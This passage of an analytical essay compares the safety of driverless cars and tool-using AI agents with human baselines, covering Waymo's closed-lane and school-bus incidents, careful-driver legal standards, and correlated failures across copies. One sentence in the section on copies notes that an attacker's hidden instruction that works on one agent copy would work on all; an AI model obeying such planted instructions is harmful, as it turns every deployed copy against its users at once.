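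People sometimes stray into roadworks, but it would be extraordinary for seven drivers to pass the same kind of cones into closed lanes on the same day. None of the incidents in October and November caused a collision or an injury, so comparing crash rates would not reveal a problem, even if the comparison included freeways. Regulators could instead count entries into closed lanes, but they would need to know how often human drivers do this, and crash databases do not record it.

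A similar problem arose with school buses. American drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights flash. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the national road safety regulator, traces one fault to an August 2025 software release that changed how Waymo's cars predict what others will do. A car would stop for a bus, calculate that it was blocking the bus, and drive on while children might still be crossing. Police issued 12 citations, and no collisions occurred. Before deciding on a recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally.

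Waymo updated its cars in November 2025 and said they now drove better than people around school buses, but the Austin school district reported five more incidents that month, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). A year later, the regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the regulator had identified came after the update. The inquiry has not yet reached a finding.

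Waymo's claim could still be true, because people also pass school buses and the fleet may do it less often. But the law on school buses is a safety property, so a single trace can violate it. Police don't excuse drivers for breaking the law less often than others do, and the Austin school district did not excuse Waymo.

### The careful driver in law

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers". The principles must also aim to make British roads safer overall than they would be without the vehicles. A fleet that is safer than the average driver but less safe than a careful and competent one would meet the second aim but not the first. The government plans to have the full scheme in place in the second half of 2027.

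A draft regulation on automated driving systems, which a United Nations working party approved in January 2026, also bases its standard on a competent and careful human driver. An older UN regulation, in force since 2021 for systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, gives numbers for such a driver. When another car cuts in, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 g (about 7.6 m/s²). The system must prevent any cut-in collision that this driver could have prevented.

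Engineers can apply a standard of this kind to one simulated situation at a time, so it does not require millions of miles of driving. It is closer to the duty of care in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety than to a crash rate. Waymo uses a similar model of a driver, who is sober and watching the danger, when it tests how well its software avoids collisions. But somebody has to choose the situations and the reaction times, and a model of how people brake doesn't describe how a careful driver would recognise a closed lane.

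### How reliable people are

*Humans are very reliable agents* (2022) suggests that driverless cars took so long because human drivers are so reliable. Americans have about one traffic death per 100 million miles. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, only one decision in 10 billion is fatal. One of the most reliable language models of the time, which researchers had trained to avoid bad outputs, still failed about three times in 100,000. By this comparison, people were several hundred thousand times more reliable. According to the essay, each further tenfold improvement would probably take about as much engineering work as the one before.

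Ivan Vendrov objected in the discussion that the model's number measures giving the right output, while the driver's measures avoiding catastrophe. People often misjudge what they see, but they survive by acting cautiously. For example, a driver who doesn't understand something on the road ahead slows down. Another commenter added that drivers can correct most wrong decisions with the next one. A driver who gets one decision in 1,000 wrong, or one every ten miles, would match the death rate in the essay if one in ten million of these errors were fatal.

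Vendrov's objection implies that engineers don't need a network that is wrong only once in 10 billion decisions if the car can detect when it is uncertain and has a safe action available. He suggested that even existing networks could almost never misread a handwritten digit if they were allowed to answer "I don't know" for the most confusing 0.2 per cent. A sceptic replied that getting a network to detect its own uncertainty was an open research problem. After hearing of methods that work fairly well, the sceptic accepted the point for digits but expected each harder task to need a lot of engineering. The cars that drove into closed lanes at speed illustrate the difficulty, because a car won't slow down as a precaution unless its software detects that something is odd.

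Human reliability also depends on surroundings that people have spent a century adapting to their own mistakes, such as wide lanes, crash barriers and steering wheels that tolerate clumsy movements. One commenter recalled tests in which drivers steered more precisely with a joystick but crashed more, because they could more easily make an extreme movement by accident.

Since 2022, driverless cars have met this requirement for serious injuries on city streets. At the essay's 100 decisions per mile, Waymo's three serious crashes amount to one in 9 billion decisions, compared with a human baseline of one in about 480 million for the same streets. The number of decisions per mile is a guess, but using the same number for both rates means it does not affect the comparison.

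### Agents that use tools

Most comparisons between language-model agents and people concern the quality of work rather than accidents. METR measures how long its tasks take skilled people, but a time horizon does not show whether the agent fails more often than they do. Hong's test for Epoch AI comes closer. No model met the standard for Epoch AI's own employees, though two of Anthropic's Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. As with drivers, the result depends on which people the agent is compared with. Real employees also sometimes fall short of what their employer expects, so that expectation is not a measured failure rate.

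Accident baselines are much scarcer. A company may know that an employee once e-mailed salaries to a customer, but it rarely knows how many such e-mails went unnoticed or how many messages its staff sent in total. For driving, the police count accidents and traffic surveys estimate how much people drive. The essay on human reliability tried to estimate how often McDonald's employees say something racist or offensive to a customer. It assumed one news story a year and used a guess that a tenth of such incidents reach the news. With 70 million customers a day, this gives one incident per 2.5 billion customers. The calculation can't show whether the guess is right, and if only one incident in 10,000 reached the news, the rate would be a thousand times higher.

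An airline could measure a human baseline by giving its staff and an agent the same requests and having reviewers check the results without knowing which came from the agent. If the staff break a rule in 2 per cent of cases and the agent in 1 per cent, each would have to handle about 1,800 requests for an 80 per cent chance of showing that the agent is better. The human half of this test is expensive, whereas the human miles in a driving study cost the researchers nothing. In the Utah pilot, physicians review the AI system's prescriptions, but unless someone reviews doctors' acne prescriptions in the same way, the state will learn how often the system errs and not whether doctors err less often.

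### Copies that fail together

Even a reliable baseline may not be enough, because copies of one agent share their faults. Suppose 4,000 human drivers each have a one in 10,000 chance per day of entering a closed lane. If they act independently, five or more will do so on the same day about once in 45 years. Waymo's cars did it twice within a month. The average rate can be the same for both groups, but a fault shared by a whole fleet could cause a hundred crashes before anyone reacts. Similarly, an attacker's hidden instruction that works on one copy of a tool-using agent will probably work on all of them.

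The usual reply is that copies can also be corrected together. Waymo's correction for school buses reached all 3,067 affected cars within 12 days, and nobody could retrain 3,000 drivers that fast. The later incidents weaken this reply, since a correction that doesn't work also reaches every car. Companies can limit the damage by releasing software to a few vehicles first, as Waymo did with this correction.

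Waymo's 271.3 million miles combine many software releases, so they are weak evidence of how safe the newest one is. If a new release raised the rate of serious crashes to the human level, the fleet would have about two on average in the first 10 million miles, with a 12 per cent chance of none.

### New victims behind a better average

If driverless cars cut deaths in a city from 100 a year to 20, some of the 20 may be people whom a human driver would not have killed. A road worker gains little from safer intersections if the same cars also enter closed lanes. The risk measure for ACAS Xu could likewise improve overall even if the system causes new collisions.

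Defenders of the criterion reply that delaying the cars also harms people, and that every safety measure shifts some risk. Airbags, for example, have killed a few people while saving many. This argument justifies using the cars, but it doesn't justify ignoring whom they endanger. Regulators can apply the criterion separately to each group of road users, and Waymo's figures show that its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers have with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

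But the evidence is weaker for smaller groups. Over the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied, Waymo's cars had three crashes with cyclists. The estimated rate was 1.19 times the human one, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69, so the true rate could have been far lower or far higher than the human one. Waymo's longer record gave a clear answer, with 9 injury crashes involving cyclists instead of an expected 65. No such comparison exists for road workers on freeways, and California acted without waiting for one.

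### Actions no person could take

An agent may also work at a scale for which there is no human record. Suppose an office clerk sends 50 e-mails a day and addresses one in 100,000 wrongly, which is about one mistake every eight years. An agent with the same error rate that sends 50,000 e-mails a day makes one every two days, so it meets the human baseline per e-mail but does far worse per day. If the owners care about the total number of leaks, they can set the baseline per day, and the agent then has to be a thousand times more reliable per e-mail than the clerk.

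Changing the unit doesn't help when people have never done the task. Nobody has a human failure rate for reading every message in a company at once, or for changing the settings of a million computers within a minute. The owners could compare the agent with the team and software that now do the nearest equivalent, but a team that updates a thousand computers a day can stop after the first few go wrong. The owners can hold an agent that changes a million within a minute to that baseline only if its tools force it to work in small batches, with a check after each one.
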